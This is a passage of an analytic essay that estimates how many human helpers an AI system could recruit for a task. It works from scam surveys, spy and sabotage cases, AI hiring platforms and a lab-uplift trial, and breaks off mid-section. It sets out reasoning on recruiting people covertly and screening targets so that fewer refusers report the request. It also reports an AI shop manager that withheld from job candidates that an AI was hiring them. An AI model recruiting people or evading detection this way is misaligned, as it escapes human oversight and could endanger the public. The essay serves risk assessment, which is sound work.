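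Some capabilities also tend to occur in the same people, so multiplying their average rates underestimates how many people have both. In the survey, 54% of adults with retirement accounts or other investments felt mostly or very comfortable managing investments, compared with 32% of adults without any. Feeling comfortable doesn't mean they were competent, but the figures illustrate the problem. If half of a group had investments, 43% of the whole group would feel comfortable. Multiplying 50% by 43% would suggest that 21.5% had both, but the actual share would be 27%.

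### Presence and access

The ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet in 2026. If 10,000 compliers were spread randomly among them, there would be an average of one for every 630,000 users. A metropolitan area with 5 million users would have about eight compliers and a less than one in 2,000 chance of having none. The chance of at least one complier would be 55% in a city with 500,000 users and under 8% in a town with 50,000.

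Internet use reaches 93% of people in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones, according to the ITU, so a metropolitan area of 5 million people might have seven compliers in a high-income country and two or three in a low-income one. Compliers are also unlikely to be spread evenly, because a chatbot may be popular in one country and unavailable in another. If all 10,000 compliers lived in a country with 300 million internet users, a metropolitan area with 5 million of those users would have about 167 compliers.

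A willing person can sometimes get to the right place for the price of a train ticket. But few compliers will qualify for a task that also requires something rarer. If compliers were spread evenly, the expected number in a group of 10,000 who both live in that metropolitan area and hold the one-in-500 licence would be 0.016. It would take 630,000 compliers to expect one such person.

The share of compliers with the necessary access depends on how many places would serve the purpose. If anyone in some type of privileged role will do, and one person in 1,000 has such a role, 10,000 compliers would include about ten. If the task requires entry to one particular archive room, and 20 people in the world have a pass, the expected number among the same 10,000 is about 0.00003. Yudkowsky and Soares's laboratory scenario is closer to the first case, since staff at any suitably equipped laboratory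 would count. A plan that depended on one named company's servers would be closer to the second.

| Capability | Base rate | Capable people among 10,000 compliers, if equally willing | If one-fifth as willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings of at least $500 | 70% of US adults | 7,000 | 3,180 |
| Savings of at least $5,000 | 38% of US adults | 3,800 | 1,090 |
| Business or real estate | 11% of US adults | 1,100 | 240 |
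| A particular licence | 1 in 500 (illustrative) | 20 | 4 |
| A privileged role | 1 in 1,000 (illustrative) | 10 | 2 |
| Presence in an area with 5 million users | 1 in 1,260 internet users | 8 | 1.6 |
| A pass to one archive room | 20 people (illustrative) | 0.00003 | 0.000006 |

### Correcting for willingness

The last column of the table allows for a correlation between capability and compliance. For a rare capability, the calculation is:

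capable share of compliers ≈ base rate × relative willingness

Relative willingness is the compliance rate of capable people divided by the compliance rate of everyone else. Take 100,000 compliers and a role that one person in 1,000 holds. If role holders comply as readily as other people, 100 of the compliers hold the role. If they comply one-fifth as readily, 20 do, and if they comply five times as readily, about 500 do.

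The short formula becomes inaccurate when the capability is common. The exact share is br/(br + 1 − b), where b is the base rate and r is the relative willingness. At one-fifth willingness, the short formula gives 7.6% as the share of compliers with $5,000 in savings, while the exact formula gives 10.9%. The results differ because savers are so numerous that their reluctance noticeably reduces the total number of compliers.

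Starting from the role holders gives the same result. If 10 million people reply, 10,000 of them hold the role. If 1% of those role holders comply, there will be 100 helpers with the role, and if only 0.2% comply, there will be 20. The compliance rate of the other 9,990,000 people doesn't affect either number.

For a rare capability, we need the compliance rate among people who have it, which general persuasion experiments can't measure. The four experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had 6,923 participants. If these were typical of the population, about seven would have a role held by one person in 1,000, far too few to show whether such people comply at 1% or 0.2%.

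The effect of a fivefold difference in willingness depends on the task. If a scheme needs one helper and would attract 100 on average, a fall to 20 hardly matters. If it would attract only one on average, a fall to 0.2 reduces the chance of getting any helper from 63% to 18%.

### Are capable people less willing?

Fraud surveys provide some evidence. From a nationally representative survey of 5,173 adults in early 2026, the Stop Scams Alliance and Gallup (2026) estimated that scammers took money from 6% of US adults in 2025, about 15 million people. The rate was higher among adults with lower incomes and among those without a bachelor's degree (7%, compared with 4% for those with one).

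If scammers reached both groups equally often, graduates were a little more than half as willing as everyone else. That would reduce 100 capable compliers to about 57, a much smaller correction than cutting them to one-fifth. But the survey counted victims per adult, and estimating attrition after a first reply requires victims per reply. Graduates may be harder to fool once a conversation has begun, or they may answer fewer strangers. They may also be more embarrassed to admit a loss.

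The Federal Reserve's *Banking* (2026) found a similar pattern for income. Non-credit-card fraud had affected 10% of adults with a family income below $50,000, compared with 7% of those with $100,000 or more. This is weaker evidence about persuasion, because the survey did not separate victims who agreed to pay from those whose account details were stolen. Aspen Institute's *A Pervasive Threat* (2025), drawing on a different national survey, emphasises that scams affect people of every income level and varied educational backgrounds.

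Better-off victims also lost more. Among people who lost money, a quarter of the higher income group lost at least $3,000. In the lower income group, a quarter lost at least $1,100 and a tenth lost at least $4,750, so between a tenth and a quarter lost $3,000 or more.

Overall, 65% of the people who experienced this kind of fraud lost money. If that share was the same in both income groups, these figures suggest that roughly 11 in every 1,000 higher-income adults lost $3,000 or more, compared with between 6.5 and 16 in every 1,000 lower-income adults. The lower-income group experienced more fraud, but it may not have had more people who lost $3,000 or more.

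Victims of long investment scams look different from scam victims in general. For *Hello, is this Anna?*, Oak and Shafiq (2025) interviewed 26 victims of romance-baiting scams (also known as pig butchering). Of these, 22 had at least a bachelor's degree and 15 worked full time. The victims' average age was 48, and their fields included engineering and finance.

Of these victims, 85% had a degree, which seems to conflict with the national survey. Part of the reason is surely how the researchers recruited them. They advertised on X, on mailing lists and in Reddit communities about scams, and accepted only people who were fluent in English and could show evidence of what had happened. The scammers had also been selective, since they drop people with little money early on. The remaining victims will tend to be well-off and well educated, even if such people are no more willing to comply than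 others, or somewhat less willing.

None of this shows how willing people with privileged access would be to comply. Income and education are poor proxies for access such as a pass to a restricted building. One-fifth as willing as others is a reasonable assumption to try in a calculation, but no measurement supports it, and the true figure might be a hundredth for a request that plainly threatened the person's job.

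The direction of the correction may also depend on what the sender offers. A payment of $2,000 appeals most to people who are short of money, so it would tend to attract compliers without savings. It could still attract people with access, because someone in a trusted position can have large debts. Even with the same offer, a task that requires a helper's savings and one that requires a helper's access pass could therefore need opposite corrections.

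### Persuading first or screening first

When a capability is rare, whether a sender looks first for willingness or for capability affects the effort of the search and the risk of discovery. Of the 10 million repliers in the earlier example, 10,000 hold the role, and 0.2% of those would comply. If the sender puts its request to everybody, 20 people with the role and nearly 100,000 without it comply, while about 9.9 million refuse. If one refuser in 10,000 reports the request, there are about 990 reports.

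If the sender could identify the role holders beforehand and approached only them, it would still get 20 compliers with the role. Only 9,980 people would hear the request and refuse, and the expected number of reports would be about one. For an AI system that can hold conversations at almost no cost but has to avoid discovery, having fewer reports could matter far more than having fewer conversations.

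Perfect identification is unrealistic. A test that classified people correctly 99% of the time would select 9,900 of the role holders, but also 99,900 people without the role. Only 9% of those selected would have the role, though that is still far higher than one in 1,000. The request would go to about 110,000 people and lead to around 11 reports.

Screening achieves much less when most people qualify. A sender that needs people with $500 in savings could avoid at most 30% of its conversations by checking first, and the checks might take more effort than they saved. Persuading first can also reveal a useful capability that the sender hadn't thought to look for.

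Even an honest, targeted invitation attracts many people who don't qualify. Oak and Shafiq posted theirs where scam victims gather and said exactly whom they wanted. Of the 64 people who filled in the screening survey, only 26 (41%) met the conditions. Some of the other 38 may have been after the $15 gift card the study offered, and the researchers were worried about fraudulent participants. Anyone who advertises for a rare capability and offers a reward has to expect unqualified people to respond too.

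### Four hundred CVs

A spy's fake job advertisement did much better at attracting people with the right access. Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean also known as Dickson Yeo, spent four or five years finding Americans who could supply information to Chinese intelligence officers. According to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Offense*, whose facts he accepted when he pleaded guilty in 2020, he set up a fake consulting company in about 2018. He told investigators that its job advertisement drew more than 400 CVs, 90% of them from US military and government personnel with security clearances.

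That is at least 360 people with clearances. The percentage comes from Yeo himself, although the Department of Justice's *Singaporean National Sentenced to 14 Months in Prison* repeats it as fact. Even if he exaggerated, the advertisement almost eliminated the loss at the capability stage, which would have been very large for a random sample of adults.

The loss at the compliance stage is harder to calculate. The Department of Justice describes three people who gave Yeo reports or information, and only one of them had answered the advertisement. That person, an Army officer at the Pentagon, wrote about how the US military withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China and received at least $2,000. One report writer from more than 400 CVs is a rate below 0.25%.

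The true rate could be considerably higher, because the statement presents the three people as examples and gives no total. Yeo also passed promising CVs to one of the intelligence officers, and the statement does not cover what happened to those applicants. There is also no sign that he tried to recruit all 400, so the low rate may reflect his limited time as much as their reluctance.

Yeo found the other two on a professional networking site. One was a civilian working on a fighter aircraft programme for the US Air Force, and the other worked at the State Department. His recruitment rate on the site can't be calculated because the number of people he approached is unknown.

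Sending a CV as a first reply shows little about willingness to betray secrets. The applicants wanted a job with what looked like an American consultancy. Those who went on to write for Yeo thought their work was for clients in Asia, and the task was ordinary for their profession. Yeo intended to go back to the Army officer, ask for classified information and admit whom he was working for, but law enforcement stopped him at the airport in November 2019 before he could. The case shows that some people with access will do paid work for a stranger, but not how many would knowingly betray a secret.

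The Yeo case also gives a little evidence on the direction of the correlation. The Air Force civilian and the State Department employee both told Yeo they had money troubles. The State Department employee was close to retirement and feared losing his pension if his employer found out, a risk that should make people with access more cautious, but he wrote the report anyway. Three people chosen by prosecutors can't establish a rate, but they fit the idea that people with privileged access can also need money.

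### One victim with a bank

Shan Hanes was the chief executive of Heartland Tri-State Bank in Elkhart, Kansas. Between May and July 2023, he sent $47.1 million of the bank's money to a cryptocurrency wallet in 11 transfers, as part of a romance-baiting scam. The bank failed and its investors lost $9 million, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's statement *Former CEO of Failed Bank Sentenced to Prison* (2024). A court sentenced Hanes to 293 months in prison. The FBI later recovered about $8 million, the Department of Justice reported.

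The median scam victim in the Stop Scams Alliance and Gallup survey lost $500, so it would take about 94,000 such victims to lose as much as Hanes transferred. A few very large losses raise the average to about $4,500 per victim, based on the survey's total of $68 billion. Even at that average, it would take more than 10,000 victims to match the amount Hanes transferred.

An inspector general's agent said that Hanes embezzled the money to cover his personal losses. If so, he had already handed over his own savings, and he was exceptional because he had the authority to move other people's money. Asking him about his personal wealth as a screening question would not have revealed most of what he could provide.

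Surveys are badly suited to finding people like him. One respondent to the Federal Reserve survey reported losing $5 million, and the researchers left that person out of their tables of losses. That is sensible when describing typical victims, since a single answer could distort the results, but it might be the most important answer in the data for estimating what scammers can obtain.

Such people can greatly increase a total even when they are extremely rare. If 100,000 compliers each sent $500, the total would be $50 million. If just one of them also had access like Hanes's, it would be about $97 million. An estimate based on typical compliers would leave out nearly half of that.

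Hanes's case is well known because it was so extreme. Here too, nobody has published how many bank executives received similar messages and ignored them, or whether the scammers knew what he did for a living when they first wrote to him. His access also did not last, because his eleven transfers over about two months destroyed the bank. Anyone who needed continuing access to a bank would have had to find another helper.

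Heartland's money could have come from elsewhere, because 94,000 people with $500 each could supply as much as one bank chief. But however many people agree to help, they can't get into a locked laboratory unless one of them can open it. For that kind of task, the calculation has to start with the number of people who have access and the rate at which those people comply.

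## Can an AI hire or teach its way around the missing capability?

An AI system that needs a task done can pay someone instead of persuading them. Hiring also lets it choose people who already have the right skill or live in the right city, and it can withhold payment until the work is done, which gives them a reason to finish. But the system needs money from the start. If the missing capability is a skill, it could instead teach someone who is willing but untrained.

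### Fifty thousand applications

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents post paid tasks for people, search the registered workers and book one through software, without a browser. By its own count, the site had 4.8 million visits and 539,000 registered workers within two weeks.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February. People had viewed them 568,948 times and sent 50,953 applications. The listings offered 12,049 places in total, since a single listing can ask for hundreds of workers. Requesters (whoever posts a task) had filled 295.

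| Step | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Views that led to an application | 50,953 of 568,948 | 9.0% |
| Applications per place | 50,953 for 12,049 | 4.2 |
| Places filled | 295 of 12,049 | 2.4% |
| Applications that led to a filled place | 295 of 50,953 | 0.58%, or 1 in 173 |

The paper's text, however, treats the 295 as listings and reports that 97.4% of the 303 listings were at least partly filled. That can't be right, because 168 were still open and requesters had cancelled another 50, which leaves only 85. The paper also attributes 194 of the 295 to nine listings, so the number must refer to places.

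The paper's breakdown by type of requester doesn't match these totals either. It adds up to 29,953 applications and gives a fill rate of 0.8%, which would be about 96 places. Depending on which figures are correct, between 0.2% and 1% of applications led to a filled place.

This loss occurred because requesters on RentAHuman hardly ever chose anyone, even though the applicants had read the task and the price and offered to do the work. Applicants outnumbered places by about four to one, yet almost all the places stayed empty. At the call centres and charities, by contrast, most people dropped out because they lost interest or refused.

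Applications were also spread unevenly, with 29 for the median listing and 7,815, or 15% of the total, for the most popular. Since one person can apply for many tasks, at most 9.5% of registered workers had applied for any of these listings. The median price was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the listings offered less than $10.

Filled places are a poor measure of completed work. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 show no filled place, because a requester can close a listing by hand. One of the researchers applied for a small online task, did it and sent a screenshot as proof. The requester never accepted the application and paid nothing. Other rejected applicants may also have done what the listing asked, so requesters may have got more out of the site than the 295 filled places suggest. Some open listings may also have found workers later.

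Twenty-nine applicants are plenty for a task that anyone can do, but may be too few for one that needs a rare skill. If the applicants resembled the general population, the chance that any of the 29 held a licence that one person in 500 holds would be under 6%. A listing that states its requirements should attract a larger share of qualified applicants, because most unqualified people won't apply. The fake consultancy that drew hundreds of CVs from people with security clearances is an extreme example.

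### Who was hiring

The site's rates would be better evidence about AI systems if AI systems had written most of the listings. In February, 99 of the 303 listings (33%) came through channels meant for software. Humans can use those channels too, and the site labelled nearly all of these requesters as human.

A larger audit, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), followed in May. It examined 779 listings that asked a person to do something, all but one from RentAHuman. Of these, 676 carried a human label, 72 an agent or bot label, and 31 the label "other". The 72 agent or bot listings came from only 20 displayed names, so a few busy accounts could explain much of what those listings have in common.

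RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told a journalist in October that most listings come from humans who run or use agents (Pérez Colomé, 2026, *Hire a human*). Users choose their own labels or the platform assigns them, and outsiders can't check them. Either way, the site mostly provides evidence about people hiring people, sometimes with an AI system handling the administrative work.

By the May audit, requesters had cancelled 404 of the 779 listings (52%), compared with 16.5% in February. A cancelled listing isn't always a failure, since the requester may have found someone elsewhere or only wanted to try the site, but the higher rate is one more sign that demand was the weak point. Applicants may also have become scarcer, since the February crowd had arrived during a burst of press coverage. In May, 375 of the listings (48%) showed no applications.

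In May, 378 listings (48.5%) required action in the physical world. In February, 91.7% of listings allowed remote work. The figures measure different things, because the February one comes from a field on the listing and the May one from people who read the whole text. A requester might mark a task as remote and still expect the worker to go out and photograph something.

Listings with an agent or bot label asked for physical action more often than those with a human label (75% against 45%), as one would expect if AI systems hire people mainly for physical work. However, 30 of the 72 agent or bot listings were for field research. The 72 listings came from only 20 names, so YeckehZaare treats the differences between the groups as unconfirmed.

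A requester who can't watch the work also has to find out whether it happened. In the May audit, 37% of the listings asked for a photo, 27% for a video and 31% for proof of the worker's identity. Each demand gives a willing person another reason to give up, or another way to do the job without satisfying the requester. YeckehZaare found no clear sign that heavier demands reduced applications after controlling for the age of the listing, but the data don't cover what workers did after applying.

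The completed jobs that journalists have described were small. In Budapest, someone earned $70 for holding up a sign for two hours for an artist who wanted to test the site. In Porto, someone earned €9 for walking in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes. Semafor mentions an agent that, while helping to run a convention, noticed the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. Liteplo says the jobs are basic because the company is focusing on tasks anyone can do, although requesters also post skilled work such as software testing.

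Semafor also reported, in a brief item, that the site had more than 11,000 job ads. That figure is probably another count of places rather than ads, since just 303 listings offered 12,049 places.

At these prices, money is a minor obstacle. The $1,984 that the AI Village agents raised for charity would have paid for 79 jobs at the February median. But none of these jobs required a licence or a pass, or put the worker at risk, so the prices can't be used to estimate what a more demanding task would cost.

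### Two shops with an AI manager

Better evidence of an AI system choosing people comes from Andon Labs, a startup that gives AI agents real businesses to run. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and an instruction to make a profit. Luna advertised for staff. Good Morning America reports that Luna invited 20 candidates to a phone interview and offered jobs to "a handful" of them. RetailWire reports that Luna made offers to about half of the applicants, after interviews of five to 15 minutes in which Luna did most of the talking. According to Fortune (2026), Luna hired two full-time workers.

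Two of the 20 people interviewed, or 10%, accepted offers. The rate per applicant is lower if Luna turned anyone away before the interviews. If Luna made about ten offers, it rejected about ten people and about eight others turned down their offers. If it made only four or five, its own rejections would account for most of the loss.

The number of initial replies is clearer for the company's café in Stockholm. Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that about 30 people applied to an advertisement written by Mona, the agent in charge. Mona hired two people, according to an AFP report in The Express Tribune (2026). If both were among those applicants, Mona hired about 7% of them.

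| Employer | Starting count | Hired | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RentAHuman requesters (Mehta and Deshkumar) | 50,953 applications | 295 places | 0.58% |
| San Francisco shop (Good Morning America, Fortune) | 20 people interviewed | 2 | 10% |
| Stockholm café (Nextgov, The Express Tribune) | About 30 applicants | 2 | About 7% |

Mona stated in the first line of its advertisement that an AI was doing the hiring. Thirty people applied, though one of the two hires, Kajetan Grzelczak, at first thought it was a joke. Luna left this fact out of its advertisement because it reasoned that including it would confuse candidates and deter good ones, and told candidates only if they asked. Nobody ran both versions of the same advertisement, so it's hard to say how many applicants the disclosure deters.

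Both agents screened fairly strictly for capability. Mona passed over people with PhDs and chose Grzelczak, who had made coffee for four years. Luna rejected computer scientists because they had never worked in a shop. The founders watched without interfering, though they had expected some of the rejected candidates to be good fits. A chatbot that relied on its existing users couldn't select people this way, and might well have to use a software engineer with no shop experience to serve customers.

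Hiring someone with the right experience didn't guarantee that they would do the job well. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that one employee in San Francisco was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It issued warnings and arranged extra training, but took no further action until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules. It then recommended dismissal, which humans at the company reviewed and carried out. One of the founders said that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner.

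The weak point here was supervision. Luna could find someone who would accept the wage and knew how to run a till, but it couldn't get that person to arrive on time and didn't replace them for months. RetailWire reports that Luna also failed to schedule any staff for opening day. These failures are from one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a later model might keep better track of its own rules.

Andon Labs also provided a lot of support that an AI system acting alone would lack. The company, not Luna, formally employs the workers, guarantees their pay and gives them legal protection. Applicants were therefore accepting a normal job with a registered firm, even though an AI manager had interviewed them. Someone offered the same job by an AI system with no company behind it would have good reason to doubt they would be paid.

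An AI system that depends on hired help also has to keep paying wages. The Stockholm café's money fell from 300,000 kronor to 18,486 in under three months, a 93.8% loss that covers all its costs, including one-off purchases at the start. The San Francisco shop had made sales but no profit by August. Employees who are there for the pay will leave when it stops, though volunteers who believe in the cause might stay. The system therefore needs an income, or a task short enough to finish before the money runs out.

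### When vacancies set the limit

The usual funnel calculation assumes that twice as many first replies will produce twice as many helpers. That stops being true when an employer has a fixed number of jobs. The number of hires is then whichever is smaller:

hires = the smaller of (vacancies) and (qualified applicants who would accept)

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a job that needs a licence, 20 of them hold it, and half of those would accept an offer. An employer with two vacancies hires two people, and another 10,000 applicants would not increase that number. An employer with 50 vacancies hires ten, and doubling the applicants would double the hires. The same applicants produce a hiring rate of 0.02% in the first case and 0.1% in the second.

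This is why the rates in the table can't be used as compliance rates. A café that needs two baristas will hire two whether 30 people apply or 3,000. The 0.58% on RentAHuman mostly reflects how few workers the requesters took on. A requester who seriously wanted to fill every place could presumably have filled far more.

Carry-through is also less of a problem for an employer, who can replace someone who fails with another applicant. If each hire has a 60% chance of doing the photograph properly, the chance of success within three attempts is about 94%. In a funnel of volunteers, someone who fails late is hard to replace because the sender has already used up most of the people who were willing. Replacement only helps if the task can wait and the first failure doesn't lead to a report to the police or the company running the AI.

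Pay has the least effect on people with a lot to lose. Someone who earns $80,000 a year and thinks a request carries a 10% chance of being sacked and spending a year out of work would need $8,000 just to break even, and more if prison were possible. The Pentagon officer who wrote a report for at least $2,000 accepted much less than a knowing traitor would be likely to demand, but he thought it was ordinary consultancy work. The price of a helper with access therefore depends heavily on how the request looks to them.

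### Sabotage in Europe

The most systematic recent counts of paid work that is plainly illegal and dangerous cover sabotage that researchers attribute to Russia. Many of the saboteurs are not trained spies. *Russia's low-level agents*, an academic study with a dataset of 145 such people active in Europe between 2022 and 2025, describes them as "cheap and plentiful".

The German broadcaster DW reports on a study that counted 110 acts of sabotage and attempted attacks in Europe between January 2022 and July 2025. People with links to Russia carried out 89 of them (81%), and the authorities foiled the other 21 (19%). The researchers warn that the true number of foiled plots is probably much higher, because intelligence services don't always disclose them. If the true number were 84, four times the known figure, the share of plots carried out would fall to 51%.

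The study also identified 131 perpetrators, an average of 1.2 per incident. Some may have escaped arrest, so this isn't an arrest rate. It does suggest that taking part was risky, since investigators identified many people.

In February 2026, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a Dutch think tank that co-wrote the earlier study, added 41 incidents in *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus*, bringing the total to 151. The share of the 151 that went ahead would be 59% if the authorities had foiled all 41 new incidents, and 86% if all 41 had gone ahead.

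The Moscow Times (2026) reports that the ICCT total includes only cases that researchers could confidently attribute to Moscow, so recent incidents are often added late. German security agencies alone recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, more than twice as many as the ICCT study attributes to Russia across Europe in about four years. Some of those suspicions will have been wrong, but the ICCT total also omits unsolved cases and plots that collapsed before anyone noticed them.

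The 81% completion rate is far above any other rate for a demanding task in this funnel because it counts only plots that had advanced far enough for the authorities or journalists to detect them. Someone who ignored the first message, refused the job or took an advance payment and disappeared would not be in the data. If 1,000 people had replied to a recruiter and ten had gone as far as a plot, an 81% completion rate would mean about eight completed acts, or 0.8% of the replies. With 100,000 replies and the same ten plots, it would be 0.008%, and the published figures are compatible with both results.

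The total number of acts is easier to interpret. Russia, which has a professional intelligence service, plenty of money and people on the ground, was behind 89 completed acts over 43 months, or about two a month across the continent. The real number is higher, perhaps several times higher, but even that suggests a well-funded recruiter doesn't get thousands of successful dangerous acts a year. Russia may not have wanted thousands, because it has to weigh each attack against the risk of retaliation, so the total reflects its restraint as well as the supply of willing people.

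"Carried out" is also a weaker standard than carry-through, because an attack can go ahead and still cause little damage or fail to change public opinion. ICCT calls the perpetrators "disposable" agents, which implies that their employers don't expect to use them for long. Recruits like these would be much less useful for a plan that needed the same person to keep working for months.

### Teaching novices in a laboratory

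An AI system that can't afford or reach skilled people might try to train the people it has. Language models do well on written tests of scientific knowledge, but those tests don't show whether a model can help a beginner do physical work.

Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work in a randomised trial of 153 people, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. The main measure was the share of people who completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, which was 5.2% in the AI group and 6.6% in the internet-only group.

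Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a substantial effect in either direction. A standard calculation from these counts gives a completion rate with AI between about one-fifth and nearly three times the rate without it. The result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, since about 95% of those who had them didn't finish, but it is much weaker evidence that the models made no difference.

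The results for individual tasks are a little more informative, because many more people succeeded at individual tasks than at the whole sequence. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. A later analysis pooled the tasks and estimated that people with AI help were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 times as likely, or about a quarter less likely, to 2.62 times as likely.

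A gain on each task should compound over a sequence of tasks. If three tasks each had a 40% success rate and AI help raised each to 56%, the share of people completing all three would rise from 6.4% to 17.6%, or 2.7-fold. There was no such rise in the trial, and a 2.7-fold gain is close to the largest that its completion figures allow. The true gain per task may be smaller than 1.4-fold. Or the models may have helped least with whichever task stopped most people, and better advice on the other tasks does little for someone stuck on that one.

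The trial also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may be better teachers. No comparable laboratory trial appears to have tested the models released in 2026. Written benchmarks can't substitute for such a trial, because the mid-2025 models already did well on them and still produced no clear improvement in the laboratory.

Teaching a skill could be useful to a sender with many willing people, even if few of them learn it. If one adult in 500 already has the skill, 1,000 willing people would include two who have it. If 5% of the others could learn it, there would be about 50 more. For skills that people can practise at home, such as basic programming, an AI tutor might therefore add more helpers than any search for experts.

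Laboratory work is harder to scale in this way because a chatbot can't supply a laboratory, as the trial did. Suppose one complier in 1,000 can get into a suitable laboratory. Among 10,000 compliers, ten could, and at the trial's 5.2% completion rate, the expected number of successes would be about 0.5. A 1.4-fold improvement in that rate would raise the expected number to 0.7 and the chance of at least one success from 41% to 52%. In practice, those ten people would probably do better than novices with or without the AI, since most people allowed into a laboratory already know how to work in one.

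## What is left when all the stages are multiplied?

Nobody has followed a large group of people from a first reply to an AI system through to a finished task, so an end-to-end calculation has to combine figures from different sources. The calculation below starts with a million first replies, which is modest for a popular chatbot but enormous for a person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a revised version of the paper that compared AI with professional canvassers, reports that the median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career, so it would take about a hundred such canvassers to reach a million.

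| Stage | Rate | Where the rate comes from | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reply | | Chosen starting count | 1,000,000 |
| Sustained engagement | 10% | Assumption | 100,000 |
| Compliance | 7% | Borrowed from deposits at scam call centres | 7,000 |
| Carry-through | 20% | Assumption | 1,400 |

Multiplying the three rates leaves about 1,400 people, before accounting for capability. None of these rates comes from people whom an AI system asked to do something consequential.

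A little evidence supports the 10%. When Chen and colleagues paid people $1 to talk to a chatbot, 72% of those who wrote one message wrote another. If the same share continued after each message, about 10% would send an eighth. The dropout rate probably falls as the least interested people leave, but some requests would need far more than eight messages of preparation.

The 7% was measured from registration to payment, so it already includes the losses at every stage in between. Multiplying it by 10% and 20% counts some of those losses twice. For the call centres' registrants, multiplying the three rates gives 1.4 payers per 1,000, but about 70 per 1,000 paid. The result is therefore 50 times too low for the request that the 7% came from. It may still be too high for other requests, because those registrants had asked to hear about an investment.

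The 20% could also be much too high or much too low. About 5% of the novices in the laboratory trial completed the core tasks, while 71% of new monthly donors to charities were still giving after a year. The 1,400 is best treated as a round number for showing how capability affects the total.

### The result by task

| What the task needs | Share of people who have it | Expected helpers | Chance of at least one |
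|---|---|---|---|
| Something half of people have | 1 in 2 | 700 | Almost 100% |
| A particular skill | 1 in 1,000 | 1.4 | 75% |
| Presence in one metropolitan area of 5 million users | 1 in 1,260 | 1.1 | 67% |
| A particular role | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0014 | 0.14% |

Half of US adults could pay $2,000 from their savings, so the first row might describe a request for that amount in the United States. If 700 people each paid, the total would be $1.4 million. But 700 is probably too high, because the 7% comes from a request for $250.

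The third row uses the 2026 estimate of 6.3 billion internet users. *Global number of Internet users increases, but disparities deepen key digital divides* (ITU, 2025) gives 6 billion, which would make the expected number 1.2. With either figure, a task that needs one person in a particular city is about as hard to staff as one that needs a one-in-1,000 skill. If a task needs both in the same person, the expected number is about 0.001.

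A million first replies would include only one person who holds the one-in-a-million role, and that person would have a 0.14% chance of getting through the other stages. It would take about 714 million first replies to expect one helper. The leading AI companies can reach almost a billion people through their chat services, so most of their users would have to reply. At the $3.68 that Chen and colleagues paid for each conversation from an unpaid advert, the replies would cost $2.6 billion.

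### A team of five

Some plans need several people with different skills. If a task has five roles, each needing a different one-in-1,000 skill, the expected number of candidates is 1.4 per role, or seven in total. Each role has a 75% chance of attracting at least one candidate, so the chance of filling all five is only about 24% (0.75⁵), even though the expected number of candidates exceeds the number of roles. In the other 76% of cases, at least one role has no candidate, even if others have spares.

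With 1.5 million replies, the chance of a complete team rises to about 50%, and with 2.8 million it reaches 90%. But if skilled people were one-fifth as willing as everyone else, the expected number per role would be 0.28, and the chance of a complete team would fall below one in 1,000.

The 24% also assumes that the roles succeed or fail independently, but they would all depend on the same AI system and a similar request. Suppose the expected number per role is equally likely to be 0.14 or 2.66, which still averages 1.4. The chance of filling a given role falls from 75% to 53%, but the chance of filling all five rises from 24% to 35%, because the higher number would apply to every role at once.

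If the five people also had to work together in one named metropolitan area, the expected number per role would be about 0.001, and the chance of a complete team would be around one in 600 trillion. A sender with money could pay for travel or hire locally, so these figures apply only to a team drawn entirely from people who happen to live there.

### Low, middle and high rates

A single result is not very informative when so many of the rates are guesses, so the next table gives each rate a low, middle and high value. All of these values are assumptions except the borrowed 7%.

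| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| Compliance | 1% | 7% | 20% |
| Capability | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| Carry-through | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Expected helpers from a million first replies | 0.01 | 14 | 1,500 |
| First replies per expected helper | 100 million | 71,000 | 670 |
| Chance of at least one helper | 1% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Each range looks reasonable and spans at most a factor of 50, but when they are all multiplied together, the high result is 150,000 times the low one.

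If the three cases are equally likely, the mean is about 505 helpers, but 99% of that comes from the high case, and none of the three cases gives a result close to the mean. The low case has a one-in-three chance of being true, and in it the sender would almost certainly get no helpers. The overall chance of getting at least one is 67%.

Equal weights are only a convention. If the high case had a 10% chance and the other two had 45% each, the mean would fall to about 156, but the chance of at least one helper would fall only to 55%. So two people could disagree by a factor of three about the expected number and still roughly agree about how likely a plan that needs one helper is to work.

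The table also assumes that all four rates are low or high together. If each rate can be low, middle or high independently, there are 81 combinations. The expected number of helpers has a mean of 66 and a median of 7, and it is below one in 19 combinations. Across all 81, the chance of getting no helpers is 21%, compared with 33% when the rates move together.

Sandberg and colleagues did something similar with earlier estimates of the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. They chose a published value for each factor at random, multiplied the values and repeated this many times. The mean was 53 million civilisations, the median was 100, and 30% of the results were below one. Most of the researchers they drew on had published totals above 100, which would make an empty galaxy practically impossible. The pessimistic results came from a few very low published values for individual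 factors.

For an AI system looking for helpers, the rates at each stage are probably partly correlated. A more persuasive system would tend to raise both engagement and compliance. Tasks that need rare access are also more likely to look dangerous, so low capability and low compliance would often occur together.

### Which rate moves the result most

Doubling any one of the four rates doubles the result, so the rate with the widest range of plausible values matters most. Varying each rate alone, with the others at their middle values, gives the following results.

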